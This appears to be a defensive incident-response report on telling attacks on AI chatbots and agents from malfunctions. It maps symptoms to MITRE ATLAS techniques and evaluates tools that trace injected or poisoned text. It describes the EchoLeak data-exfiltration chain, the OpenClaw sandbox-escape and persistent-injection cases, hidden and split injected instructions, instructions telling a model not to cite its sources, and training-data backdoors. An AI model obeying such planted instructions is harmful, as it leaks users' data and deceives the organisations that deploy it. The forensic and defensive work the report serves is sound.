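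Grok's instructions caused the incidents in both May and July, so swapping the system prompt would have given similar results each time. In July an update reactivated old instructions by mistake, which makes that incident a malfunction. In May an employee deliberately changed the prompt without authority, which compromised the system's integrity. Whether that was an attack depends on whether the employee was acting as an adversary or carelessly skipped a review, and xAI gave no motive in its statement.

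## Turning a suspicion into a testable attack hypothesis with ATLAS

The first checks can trace a wrong reply to a help page without showing whether an adversary planted the error there. To plant it, an adversary would have to find out which pages the chatbot reads and get permission to edit one of them. An employee who publishes a promotion too early already has that permission and has no reason to probe the chatbot. A responder who suspects an attack can therefore work out what else the attacker must have done and look for evidence of it. ATLAS helps because its entries describe what a technique requires and its case studies show which steps came before it.

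The work has five steps.

1. Describe the symptom without naming a cause.
2. List the ATLAS techniques that could produce it, with an accidental cause beside each.
3. For each technique, write down the access the adversary needed and the traces that the earlier steps would have left.
4. Look for those traces.
5. Infer the adversary's goal from the tactics that the confirmed steps reach.

### The free-returns reply, step by step

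Suppose the shop's logs show that since 14:03 on Tuesday, 212 of 215 replies about returns have said that returns are free. These replies went to customers in every region, and replies on other subjects look normal. That is a good description for step 1. "Someone has hijacked the chatbot" and "the model has drifted" are bad descriptions because each assumes a cause, and colleagues who read it will tend to look only for that cause.

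A precise description also helps rule out candidates. In direct prompt injection (AML.T0051.000), a user types the hostile instruction. MITRE warns that the effects can last for a whole session, but that session normally belongs to the same user. One customer's prompt could spoil 212 replies to other people only if their sessions share memory or a conversation. If an engineer confirms that they share neither, the responder can rule out direct prompt injection.

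Three others remain for step 2. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model fetches documents before answering, and RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) means planting content in those documents. Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) means planting text that instructs the model. The two overlap, since poisoned content can be an instruction or just a false statement. Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) covers an intruder who rewrites the system prompt.

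It is safer to read the list before applying the platform filter, which would hide the third candidate. MITRE labels that technique for agentic AI only, although an intruder can rewrite a plain chatbot's system prompt just as easily. The entry for using a stolen web session cookie (AML.T0091.001) is labelled only for predictive AI, yet it appears in a case study about Lenovo's support chatbot, which runs on a language model.

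The accidental causes have to come from another source. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella et al., 2025), MITRE's framework for choosing security controls, notes that accidental threats may have similar consequences to attacks and that defenders should deal with them too, but it covers only adversarial threats. For the shop, the engineers and the people who edit the help pages can supply the rival explanations: the promotion page that went live early and the update that dropped the returns policy.

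Step 3 turns each candidate into a claim that the records could contradict.

| Hypothesis | Access the adversary needed | Traces to expect | Finding that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An outsider planted a false sentence in a help page (AML.T0070) | Permission to edit the page, or a public form whose entries the chatbot later looks up | An edit from an unfamiliar account or address | A complete edit history contains only the employee's edit, from her usual computer, and she confirms it |
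| An outsider planted an instruction to the model (AML.T0051.001) | The same | Text addressed to the model, perhaps in tiny or background-coloured letters | The wrong replies continue in a test copy without any of the recently edited pages |
| An intruder rewrote the system prompt (AML.T0081) | A staff account or server that can change it | An unfamiliar login and a prompt version that nobody approved | The hash of the live prompt matches the last approved version |

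Some attack steps always leave a trace, and others only sometimes do. Nobody can plant a sentence in a help page without changing the page, so a complete edit history with no suspicious edit is strong evidence against that hypothesis. An adversary doing reconnaissance may ask the chatbot which documents it uses, which would show up in the prompt log, but MITRE points out that public documentation can contain the same information. The absence of such questions therefore proves little, and so does their presence, since ordinary customers also ask chatbots where their answers come from.

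In step 4, the responder needs to record one of three results for each trace: found, not found in records that would have contained it, or no usable records. To tell the last two apart, staff can use an outside account to add a harmless, marked sentence to a test page, then check whether the edit history and the retrieval log recorded it. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense is working on tools for such rehearsals. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes initial scenarios that include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, with code that the center plans to release.

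Kressel and colleagues divide an AI system into four elements: the environment (infrastructure and network), the platform (applications and operating system), the model and the data. These make a reasonable checklist of places to search, but "data" here covers only training and tuning data, so a responder who follows the list literally could overlook the help pages.

The investigation may also have to go beyond ATLAS. If someone made the edit through an unfamiliar login, the responder has to find out how they got the employee's password and what else they did with it. ATLAS has an entry for stolen accounts, Valid Accounts (AML.T0012), but it is brief and links to the matching technique in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for ordinary networks. The ATLAS entry for data theft by conventional means (AML.T0025) does little more than refer the reader to ATT&CK. An investigation that uses only ATLAS may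 explain the chatbot's reply but leave the intruder with access to the payroll system.

### Symptoms, techniques and rival malfunctions

The table gives starting points for seven techniques. Names, identifiers, tactics and maturity levels come from release 2026.07 of the data file. Searching by identifier works best because names change. For example, MITRE now calls AML.T0020 "Training Data Poisoning", but another entry in the same file still uses "Poison Training Data".

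| Symptom | Candidate technique | Rival malfunction | Trace that separates them | Possible goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model ignores its instructions or uses a tool nobody asked for | LLM Prompt Injection, AML.T0051 (Execution; realized) | An ambiguous or contradictory instruction after an update | Text in a prompt, document or tool result that tells the model to do this | Data theft, fraud, disruption |
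| After retraining, the model is wrong about one subject or one kind of input | Training Data Poisoning, AML.T0020 (an example in MITRE's definition of Persistence; realized) | Mislabelled or unrepresentative data | Records on that subject that someone added or changed outside the usual process | A lasting foothold, targeted errors, general damage |
| Answers repeat a falsehood from a document | RAG Poisoning, AML.T0070 (Persistence; demonstrated) | A stale or premature page | Who edited the document, and by what route | Fraud, false information, delivery of a prompt injection |
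| The service is slow or refuses requests | Denial of AI Service, AML.T0029 (Impact; demonstrated) | A busy sale, lost servers, software that keeps retrying | Heavy requests from coordinated accounts that have no use for the answers | Disruption, cover for a theft |
| The bill rises but the service works | Cost Harvesting, AML.T0034 (Impact; feasible) | An agent stuck in a loop, longer prompts after an update | Outside requests or planted text that caused the extra work | Financial harm |
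| Accuracy declines over weeks | Erode AI Model Integrity, AML.T0031 (Impact; realized) | Drift | Errors concentrated on manipulated inputs from a few sources | Lost confidence, wasted staff time |
| A classifier misses particular items | Evade AI Model, AML.T0015 (Impact in case study AML.CS0058; realized) | Item types missing from the training data, a faulty sensor | Earlier versions of the same item with small changes, submitted until one passed | Getting malware past a detector, passing a face or voice check |

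Maturity levels shouldn't decide the order of the search. Cost Harvesting has the lowest level in the table, but if the symptom is a tenfold bill, the responder has to consider it. Levels can also differ within a technique. Prompt injection and its direct form are both classed as realized, while the indirect form is only demonstrated.

The main objection to this approach is that almost any failure can be mapped to an ATLAS technique. External Harms (AML.T0048) alone includes financial, reputational, societal and user harm, so it matches every AI failure that hurts somebody. A technique number can then make a suspicion look more rigorous than it is. This criticism is fair when organisations decide what an event was before attaching identifiers to it, as they often do.

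That criticism is weaker against a hypothesis that predicts traces, because such a hypothesis can fail. If the shop's edit history is complete and contains only the employee's edit, the claim that an outsider edited the page is wrong, even if the symptom fits AML.T0070 well. The outsider could have written directly to the vector database instead, and MITRE mentions both break-ins and abuse of the normal import process as ways to get content into such a database. But this is a different hypothesis. It requires access to a server and predicts a database entry that matches no published page, which the responder can look for in the copy made at the start. If the responder explains every failed prediction by assuming a more skilful attacker who left fewer traces, the hypothesis no longer predicts anything. It helps to write down what would count against each candidate before opening the logs.

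### Why a technique does not reveal the goal

ATLAS lists prompt injection under one tactic, Execution, in which the adversary's immediate aim is to get the model to carry out their instructions. Those instructions can serve different goals. In the EchoLeak exercise (AML.CS0059), researchers used an injection to steal data. In AML.CS0062, an injection made an agent call its search tool with a malicious argument, which let researchers run their own code on the host computer. ATLAS also describes injections that make an agent translate a paragraph into fifty languages just to waste the owner's money. On the shop's help page, an injection could send customers to a false refund form and collect their card numbers.

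Poisoning has the same ambiguity. MITRE's definition of Persistence includes poisoned training data as an example of what adversaries leave behind to keep their foothold. But Erode Dataset Integrity (AML.T0059), in which an adversary spoils part of a dataset so that its owners waste effort on corrections, belongs to Impact. A responder who has found 300 altered records knows the method. To infer the goal, they need to know what the records do to the model, such as installing a hidden trigger or just degrading its performance.

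Visible damage isn't a reliable guide either. According to MITRE's definition of Impact, "business processes can look fine, but may have been altered" for the adversary's benefit. A shop's chatbot could pass every quality check and still mishandle refund requests from one group of accounts. MITRE adds that adversaries may use Impact techniques as cover for a breach of confidentiality, so a responder who has traced an outage to a flood of hostile requests still has to check whether any data left the system during the outage.

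The most visible harm from an attack is sometimes a side effect. In AML.CS0057, Storm-2139 used exposed credentials to get into customers' accounts on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, then sold access to other people, who made abusive images. The account holders lost money. Someone who saw only the unexpected charges would probably find Cost Harvesting in ATLAS and conclude that an adversary wanted to hurt them financially. In its entry, MITRE rules out this reading by separating cost harvesting from hijacking, in which adversaries want the computing power for their own use. Finding out where the outputs went would have helped more in identifying the motive than knowing the size of the bill.

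Step 5 therefore uses the whole chain. If the confirmed steps reach Collection and Exfiltration, the adversary was probably after data. If they stop at Persistence because staff contained the incident early, the responder should record the goal as unknown.

### A complete chain: EchoLeak

EchoLeak is useful for practice because MITRE has recorded all twelve steps, numbered from 0. There are no logs from a real victim, so the last column of the table lists the expected traces of each step in a company's records.

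| Step | Technique and tactic | What the researchers did | Expected trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–2 | LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065), Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066) and Stage Capabilities (AML.T0079); all Resource Development | Wrote the hidden instructions, put them in a business-like email and set up a web address to receive data | None, because this happened on the researchers' side |
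| 3 | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093); Initial Access | Sent the email to a Microsoft 365 inbox | The email and the mail server's log |
| 4 | LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068); Defense Evasion | Phrased the instructions as harmless business text | The wording of the email |
| 5 | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070); Persistence | Relied on the system to add the email automatically to the database that Copilot searches | An entry in that database |
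| 6 | LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered (AML.T0051.002); Execution | Waited for the user to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the email | The email in the list of retrieved documents |
| 7 | Data from AI Services: RAG Databases (AML.T0085.000); Collection | Had Copilot gather sensitive emails, files or project details | Retrieved files that the user's question didn't call for |
| 8 | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation (AML.T0067); Defense Evasion | Kept the email out of the visible attribution and used a link format that escaped redaction | A reply that draws on the email without citing it |
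| 9 | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077); Exfiltration | Had Copilot include an image whose web address contained the secret | The address in the raw output |
| 10 | Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025); Exfiltration | Routed the image request through a Microsoft Teams service that the browser's security rules allowed | An outgoing request to an unfamiliar address |
| 11 | External Harms (AML.T0048); Impact | Nothing further; MITRE notes the harm that a real attack could do | Any later use of the data |

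Suppose a company first notices this attack when an employee asks Copilot to summarise a project and sees an empty image frame under the answer. An innocent explanation is that Copilot copied an image link from a newsletter in the same inbox. Both explanations predict an outside email in the database, the same email among the retrieved documents and an image address in the raw output, so finding all three would not show which explanation is correct.

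The contents of the image address can distinguish an attack email from an ordinary newsletter. A newsletter's link might contain a tracking code, but there is no reason for it to contain the budget of the employee's project. The email's wording also helps, because newsletters don't normally include instructions on how to format an answer or which sources to leave out. A responder with little time should check these two things first.

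The chain also shows where the hypothesis could fail. If the hostile email is in the inbox but a reliable retrieval log shows that Copilot never fetched it, the chain breaks at step 6. Somebody attempted an attack, but it didn't cause the empty frame.

If only steps 3 to 6 had left traces, the responder would know that an outsider's instructions reached Copilot, but not what they were for. Steps 7, 9 and 10 point to data theft. Three of the twelve steps happened before the victim had anything to record, so a gap at the start of a chain is normal.

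The technique chosen in step 3 also determines where to look for evidence. Hostile text that arrives through an inbox or a support form is AML.T0093. If an agent picked it up from the adversary's own website, it is Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078). If a malicious tool inserted the text into its own result, it is AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Runtime Response (AML.T0110.002). All three can give the model the same text, but the evidence would be in the mail server, the browsing log and the tool's code respectively.

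### MITRE's OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can take actions on its users' computers and accounts without continuous supervision. In February 2026, MITRE published a rapid investigation that mapped four reported attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS (MITRE, 2026).

| Date and case study | How the attack began | What it achieved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 January, AML.CS0048 | A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet | Passwords and keys from the configuration file, and full control inside the agent's container |
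| 26 January, AML.CS0049 | Researchers published a *skill* (an add-on) with a malicious prompt hidden inside | The ability to run any code on the user's computer |
| 1 February, AML.CS0050 | A researcher built a web link that changed the agent's settings when a user clicked it | Escape from the sandbox and commands on the host computer |
| 3 February, AML.CS0051 | Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid an injection in a web page | Lasting instructions in the agent's future system prompts, and remote control through a server |

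The same few techniques kept appearing, especially direct and indirect prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) described them as chokepoints that adversaries rely on. Responders therefore have good reason to check the configuration file early, since a change there can outlast the session that caused it.

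The recurrence of these techniques across the four cases is a poor reason to call them the most likely, because all four cases came from security researchers and reflect what they found worth demonstrating. MITRE also treats maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood, which is questionable because the grade doesn't measure frequency.

MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web pages, users' commands and the output of third-party skills in its memory in the same way, with no trust level attached. Some traces will therefore be missing however carefully a responder searches. If the memory contains an instruction to forward invoices, the responder can't tell from the memory alone whether it came from the owner or a web page. That result belongs under "no usable records" and is not evidence for or against an attack.

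The investigation also shows how far the catalogue can lag behind events. MITRE's February table filed malicious skills under compromised AI software. The more specific entries for a compromised agent tool (AML.T0010.005) and AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) date from 30 March, two months after the researchers published their skill. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has since moved ATLAS to monthly releases, and that a phase of work ending in April 2026 helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Faster releases shorten the gap but can't close it, because some victims will be attacked with a new technique before it is catalogued. Responders who find no suitable entry should describe the suspected method in plain words and predict its traces as they would for a listed technique, because forcing it into the nearest entry may bring in the wrong assumptions about access.

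Teams can do much of steps 2 and 3 before anything goes wrong. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a community-maintained draft, combines ATLAS with diagrams of how data moves through the system. It covers the agent, the gateway that authenticates and routes requests, the connections to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and the skills marketplace. For each route on such a diagram, a team can ask what traces an attack would leave and whether anyone records them. The shop could do this for its chatbot in an afternoon. It would probably find that its help pages keep no edit history, and could switch one on before an incident.

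## Prompt injection or model error

To tell prompt injection from a model error, a responder has to find the text that produced the wrong reply, then find out who put it there and why. A help page's edit history can show who changed the page, but not whether the change affected the chatbot's reply. Even if the page contains a hostile sentence, the model may have made up the reply without following it.

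### Why the reply alone rarely settles the question

A language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens. Before the shop's chatbot answers, software joins the system prompt, the customer's question and the retrieved help pages into that sequence, and the model predicts what should follow. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than a document. This training makes the model more likely to do so but doesn't guarantee it. The model applies the same computation to every part, so a sentence in a help page can still steer the reply as an instruction would.

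Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *PromptLocate* that models trained to resist injected instructions remain vulnerable to attacks designed against them, and often lose some general ability. Developers can also restrict what a model may do, but an attacker can work within the restrictions. The shop's chatbot must be able to discuss returns, so no rule about permitted actions would stop it from saying that returns are free.

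An injected answer reads like any other answer. A chatbot might also say that returns are free because it invented a policy, or because it misread an instruction that returns are free for faulty goods. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model gives a specific wrong answer with and without an attack. For each question in three datasets, they chose a false answer and planted three texts supporting it in the model's knowledge base. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, then gave the false answer to between 39% and 68% of the questions, depending on the dataset. Without the planted texts, it still gave the false answer to 5%, 9% and 17% of the questions in the three datasets. Some of these may be accidental matches, because the researchers counted any reply containing the words of the false answer.

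A failed injection can also look like a model error. Jia and colleagues note that hostile text may stop a model from doing its proper task even when the model doesn't carry out the attacker's. The user then gets a muddled answer.

### Four routes for hostile text

| Route | What the adversary does | Who gets the bad output | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct injection | Types an instruction into a conversation with the model | Normally only that user | Usually until the session ends |
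| Indirect injection | Puts an instruction in an email, web page, document or tool result | Anyone whose request makes the model read it | Until someone removes the text |
| Retrieval poisoning | Plants false or hostile text in the documents the system searches | Anyone whose question retrieves it | Until the text and its database copy are gone |
| Memory poisoning | Gets false or hostile text into an agent's saved notes or record of past tasks | Whoever uses that memory | Even after the original message or page has gone |

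Retrieval poisoning does not need an instruction. A plain statement that the shop accepts all returns for free can produce the wrong reply, and a search for suspicious commands will miss it.

Poisoned memory is easy to overlook. A responder may delete the web page that started the trouble but leave the agent's note about it in place. Poisoned memory may also affect only some requests. Wang and colleagues tested attacks on an agent that works with health records. Three of the 50 past tasks supplied from its memory were malicious and contained a trigger, and the most successful attack worked 93% of the time. A responder who replays ordinary requests without the trigger may see nothing wrong.

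### Reconstructing what the model saw

The responder begins by rebuilding the exact text that went into the model for one faulty reply. This text includes the system prompt, the conversation, the retrieved passages in their original order, the descriptions and results of any tools, and anything retrieved from memory. A screenshot of the help page is a poor substitute because it doesn't show white letters on a white background. The model can still read them, since software usually strips out colours and font sizes before passing it the page.

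The responder can quickly check the reconstructed input by comparing its token count with the one in the log. If the log records 3,460 input tokens and the reconstruction has 3,100, the model received about 360 tokens that the responder hasn't found, enough for a long paragraph. A matching count is some evidence that the versions are the same, but an edited page can be as long as the original, so comparing hashes is a better test.

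If the fully reconstructed context contains nothing about free returns, the documents probably didn't supply the answer, and a model error or a missing line in the system prompt becomes more likely. The same finding is very weak evidence if the context is incomplete. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that teams that observe only inputs and outputs struggle to distinguish contaminated documents, a faulty outside service and a hallucination. With the full context, the responder can at least compare the outside service's recorded result with what it should have returned.

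### Searching the context for instructions

The next step is to search the raw text for instructions to an assistant. Obvious signs are commands to ignore earlier instructions, use a particular tool or leave out a source. The search should cover comments in the page's code, image descriptions, invisible characters, text inside images, other languages and encoded text.

Failing to find an injected instruction is only weak evidence that no attack occurred. The adversary may have planted a plain falsehood, phrased the instruction as normal business prose, or split it into pieces that each look harmless. Jia and colleagues tested split instructions using product reviews. For each of 30 products, they mixed seven genuine reviews with three that together formed one injected prompt, meant to make a model's summary complain of poor quality. One version of the attack succeeded for 57% of the products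 and another for 30%. Against the second, a standard detector that read each review separately missed 69% of the planted reviews and flagged 60% of the genuine ones.

Jia and colleagues' tool, PromptLocate, missed 2% and flagged 1% in the same test. It normally splits text where the meaning shifts between neighbouring words, but in this experiment each review was one segment. A specially trained model then checks longer and longer stretches from the beginning until it classifies one as contaminated. The tool marks the segment that changed the result, sets it aside and repeats the search. Finally, it searches the text following each marked instruction for material that belongs to the attacker's task, using another small model to check whether that material makes the surrounding text less predictable.

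PromptLocate was tested on seven language tasks, with 4,900 contaminated samples for each of seven attacks. Its output overlapped with the true injected text by 0.94 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it took about 11 seconds per sample on a modest graphics processor. In a separate test on AI agents, it recovered 96% of the injected words in banking tasks but only 73% in tasks on the messaging service Slack.

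PromptLocate is hard for a responder to use mainly because it starts from text already known to be contaminated, while the responder is still trying to establish whether an injection exists. It also depends on finding an instruction, so it is unsuited to false statements that contain no instruction.

Asking the chatbot which passage it used is quicker, but an attacker can influence that answer too. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to cite the texts behind wrong answers. On one dataset, it identified 88% of the planted texts, but only 50% when each planted text included a sentence telling the model not to cite it.

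### Removing passages and running the model again

Finding an instruction doesn't show that it had any effect. The responder therefore replays the request with a suspect passage removed or replaced by a neutral one of similar length. The other passages must stay the same, or the search system may fill the gap with a second copy of the same falsehood. The replay should run without access to live tools or the internet, because an injected instruction could otherwise make the model send out confidential data again.

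In the shop's case, 212 of 215 replies about returns (98.6%) were wrong. If the responder removes a help page and the chatbot then gives two correct replies in a row, the page almost certainly contributed to the fault, because this would happen by chance only about 0.02% of the time, assuming the runs are independent. If the responder removes an obvious injected command and the wrong replies continue, somebody probably attempted an attack that didn't cause this anomaly, though another copy of the command may still be in the context.

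Removing passages one at a time can miss planted text that appears in several of them, so an unchanged reply doesn't prove that the documents are clean. If an attacker planted five copies of a false statement, removing any one leaves four, and the reply stays wrong. Wang and colleagues ran this test on long documents in which they had inserted the same malicious instruction five times, and it found only 13% to 18% of the affected passages.

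The responder can also try each passage alone. This catches the five copies but misses two passages that work only together, such as one that tells the model to repeat Bob's favourite phrase and another that says what the phrase is. The *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory, handles both situations. Let v be 1 if a set of passages produces the wrong answer and 0 if it doesn't. Someone adds the passages in a random order and records how much v rises when passage i goes in:

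contribution of i = v(earlier passages and i) − v(earlier passages)

The Shapley value is the average contribution over all possible orders. With five copies, each one raises v only when it comes before the other four, which happens in a fifth of the orders.

| Planted passages | Score when removed singly | Score when tried alone | Shapley value of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five, each sufficient | 0 | 1 | 1/5 |
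| Two that work only together | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Two copies of each of those two | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| An unrelated passage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker who duplicates a pair of passages can therefore defeat both simple tests. The responder can check for this by removing all the retrieved passages at once. If the model still gives the wrong answer, the cause may be in the system prompt, the memory or the training data. If it stops, at least one passage contributed to the error, and the responder can add the passages back in groups.

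TracLLM automates a search of this kind. It divides the context into groups, estimates how much each contributes, keeps the five that contribute most and splits each of them in half. For 200 passages, six rounds are enough to reduce the groups to single passages. TracLLM scores contributions by the change in the probability of the recorded answer instead of 0 or 1, and combines Shapley values with the two simpler tests.

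In the tests on long documents, TracLLM found 77% to 84% of the affected passages, partly because some instructions straddled two passages, which left more than five to find. It took 6 to 11 minutes per answer on a server with four high-end graphics processors. Trying each passage alone was nearly as accurate and took about five seconds. When two texts had to work together, though, trying each alone found 14% of the planted passages, while TracLLM found 95%. It makes sense to run the quick tests first.

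TracLLM returns a fixed number of passages, five in these experiments, whether or not anyone planted them. With a single injected instruction, only 24% of the passages it returned were malicious. A passage's inclusion is therefore a reason to inspect it, but not enough reason to suspect its author.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a tool for tracing poisoning attacks on retrieval systems. It takes a question and the wrong answer a user reported, fetches the five most relevant texts, and has a language model judge whether each one encourages that answer. It sets aside the texts that do and fetches more until it has five that don't. Across three attacks and three question datasets, 97.4% to 99.6% of its judgements were correct. It cannot trace attacks that produce random errors rather than a particular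 wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues recognise that a model may give a wrong answer without an attack. To check for this, they remove the texts that RAGForensics identified and ask the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, they conclude that an attack didn't cause it. That conclusion is reasonable when the model learned a falsehood in training, but an intruder could also have altered the system prompt, which the check leaves in place. A changed answer doesn't prove an attack either, because the judging model decides whether a text encourages the answer "regardless of whether it is correct". A promotion page that an employee published too early would meet that condition just as well as an outsider's forgery.

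### What happens when the attacker knows the method

Newer methods look inside the model instead of running it repeatedly. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses a model's *attention*, the weights that control how much it draws on each earlier token. In *What Guides the Agent?* (2026), Gao, Zhang and colleagues train a separate network to find the text that guided an agent's choice of tool. Their system, AttnLocate, then checks whether the source of that text had the authority to direct the action. They tested it on cases that included hostile instructions in tool results and tool descriptions.

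| Method | Access it needs | Result in tests | Time or effort | Against an attacker who adapts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TracLLM | The model's output probabilities; a cruder version needs only its replies | Found 77–84% of affected passages in long documents, and 79–89% of planted texts in retrieval systems | 6–11 minutes for long documents; about 2 minutes for retrieval | A mathematical guarantee in two simplified situations |
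| PromptLocate | Its own small models; none to the model that gave the answer | Overlap of 0.94–0.98 with the injected text | About 11 seconds | Overlap of 0.86–0.96 in eight attacks |
| RAGForensics | The documents, the search system and any capable language model | 97.4–99.6% of judgements correct | At least one model call per text | At least 96.4% correct in two kinds of attack |
| AttnLocate | The answering model's internal attention weights | Caught 93.4% of unauthorised actions, with false alarms in 6.7% of the other cases | Gao and colleagues give no time | They report no such test |

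The percentages measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other. A shop that rents its model can't use AttnLocate, because the provider doesn't normally expose the attention weights. AttnLocate also did worse on longer inputs, catching 97% of unauthorised actions when the input had at most 256 tokens and 86% when it had more than 2,048. Working assistants often read far more than 2,048 tokens.

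The attacks designed against RAGForensics were fairly simple. In one, the planted text claimed that it would lead the model to the correct answer; in the other, it included the correct answer alongside the false one. Jia and colleagues tried harder to defeat PromptLocate. They scattered full stops through the injected text, reversed the order of instruction and data, and optimised the wording against the detector. The tool did well, but they assumed that someone had already noticed the contamination, and PromptLocate would not be used on an attack that went unnoticed.

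TracLLM's guarantee covers attacks in which any one of the planted texts is enough for the attack to work, or in which all of them are necessary. Real attacks can fit neither case, for instance when any two of five planted texts are enough. The guarantee also requires that the attacker planted no more texts than the tool returns.

All four methods locate influential text, and the researchers tested them mainly on text they had planted themselves. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often the methods would implicate a careless employee.

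### Who wrote the passage, when, and for whose benefit

Once the responder has found an influential passage, the edit history, login records and import logs become the main evidence. Their dates need some care, because text older than the anomaly can still have caused it. The shop may have written the sentence two years ago but added that page to the chatbot's documents on Tuesday, or updated the search software so that the page now ranks higher. An attack is less likely if the text is also older than the chatbot, since the author could hardly have had the chatbot in mind.

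If there is no edit history, the responder can compare backups. If a sentence is absent from Monday's backup but present in Wednesday's, someone added it within those two days, but the backups don't show who. The responder should then report that a document caused the reply and that the sentence's origin is unknown.

Asking who benefits is the weakest test and belongs last. Free returns benefit every customer with an unwanted jacket, but few of those customers will have attacked the shop. An attack may also have no obvious beneficiary, because the adversary may be testing access or trying to cause trouble. The test is more useful when the output contains something specific, such as a bank account number, a link to a newly registered website or a recommendation for one obscure product, because the responder can investigate who controls it.

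### The call-centre chatbot

In the AI Safety Institute's invented case of the call-centre chatbot, the hostile instruction was in the FAQ database. Company G, which supplied the model, and Company H, which fine-tuned it, both found nothing wrong. Company I, which used the chatbot, can't tell from their reports whether the cause was an injection or an innocent FAQ error, because a normal model with normal training could give the wrong reply in either case.

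Company I would have learned more by reconstructing twenty of the faulty replies. If they all included the same FAQ entry, it could then have read that entry in its raw form. The institute's attacker wrote an instruction to promise free returns in response to any enquiry that used the document, so searching the entry for instructions should find it, but searching customers' messages would not.

A replay with four combinations could then separate the document from the fine-tuning.

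| | With the suspect FAQ entry | With a clean FAQ entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company H's fine-tuned model | Free returns | Correct policy |
| Company G's original model | Free returns | Correct policy |

This pattern is expected if the entry alone causes the fault. If only the fine-tuned model promised free returns, and did so with both entries, Company H's training would be the better place to look. If the fault occurred only when the fine-tuned model was given the suspect entry, the two companies would have to investigate together. In that case, fine-tuning might have made the model more willing to follow instructions in documents.

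The replay still wouldn't show that an outsider wrote the entry. The institute's scenario specifies an attacker, but a real Company I would need to find the edit. The institute notes that indirect injection often leaves few traces in conventional logs, and that the cause may be hidden in how an outside source updates its data. Without records of those updates, Company I could correct the FAQ and explain the reply, but it couldn't tell whether the cause was an attack or a malfunction.

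### EchoLeak

In EchoLeak, the 2025 demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an outsider's email made Copilot put confidential material into the web address of an image. Someone could easily mistake the resulting broken image for a model error, since language models invent web addresses. But it would be very hard for hallucination to explain both confidential text in the address and a request to a server an outsider controls.

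A search for crude commands could miss the email, because the researchers had disguised it as business text. If the retrieval log shows that Copilot read it, investigators can replay the request on an isolated copy without the email, and the image address should disappear. If the company had kept only the visible answer, it would have lost most of this evidence.

### Instructions that nobody aimed at the model

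Text can steer a model even when its author meant no harm. In one incident that Wang and colleagues describe, Google's AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off. The suggestion came from a joke comment on the forum Reddit. TracLLM can identify the comment, and removing it should change the answer, but in this report's terms the incident was a malfunction because there was no adversary.

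The free-returns reply could have a similar cause. Suppose a manager wrote an instruction in the staff handbook for people answering the telephone: "During the October promotion, tell everyone who asks that returns are free." A colleague then imported the whole handbook into the chatbot's documents a month before the promotion. The reconstructed context contains the instruction, the chatbot follows it, and the wrong replies stop when the responder removes it. Every replay test gives the same result as it would for an injection.

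The manager's sentence is visible, makes sense to the staff it was written for and predates the import. By contrast, a sentence in invisible letters telling an assistant not to mention its source has no such ordinary use. An attacker may imitate a staff notice, however, so the responder should still check the account that made the edit and ask the manager whether she wrote it.

Gao and colleagues have AttnLocate classify an action as malicious if the text that guided it came from a source without enough authority. If the handbook has no authority over the chatbot, AttnLocate would classify the manager's innocent note as malicious. If the shop trusts its handbook, AttnLocate would classify an intruder's edit as benign as long as the intruder had used the manager's account. The rule is sensible for deciding whether to block an action, but a verdict also depends on who wrote the text and what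 they intended.

Text that someone deliberately wrote for AI systems is harder to classify. A supplier might state openly on its product page that shopping assistants should recommend its most expensive kettle. If the shop's chatbot obeys, the supplier has influenced it on purpose, but may think of the sentence as advertising. Hidden text, or a command to ignore the shop's instructions, would be good evidence of an attack on the chatbot's integrity. If the visible sentence is the only evidence, the responder should record that it steered the chatbot and leave the verdict undetermined until the supplier explains it. Meanwhile, the shop can stop the chatbot from reading that page.

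## Poisoned training data or bad data

Suppose the shop's staff remove every document and saved note from the chatbot's context and restore the approved system prompt, but the chatbot still says returns are free. The cause is then probably in the model itself. Someone may have poisoned the training data by planting the answer there, or the shop may have fine-tuned the model on chat logs from a week last October when returns were free.

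Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps to make the recorded answer to each example more probable. It works the same way whether someone wrote the example in good faith or to cause harm, so nobody can tell which from the weights. The responder has to examine the training records, which most companies that deploy AI have never seen.

### Poisoning and its innocent rivals

Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an adversary who controls 1% of the training messages can make a spam filter useless. The paper also described focused attacks, which stop the victim from receiving particular emails.

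A *backdoor* is harder to notice. The attacker adds training records that always pair a trigger, such as a rare string or a white patch in the corner of an image, with an output the attacker has chosen. The model learns the connection but behaves normally when the trigger is absent, so ordinary quality tests miss the backdoor. MITRE notes that adversaries can do some of this preparation offline, in which case the victim's logs will not record it.

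| Cause | What the responder sees | Where to look |
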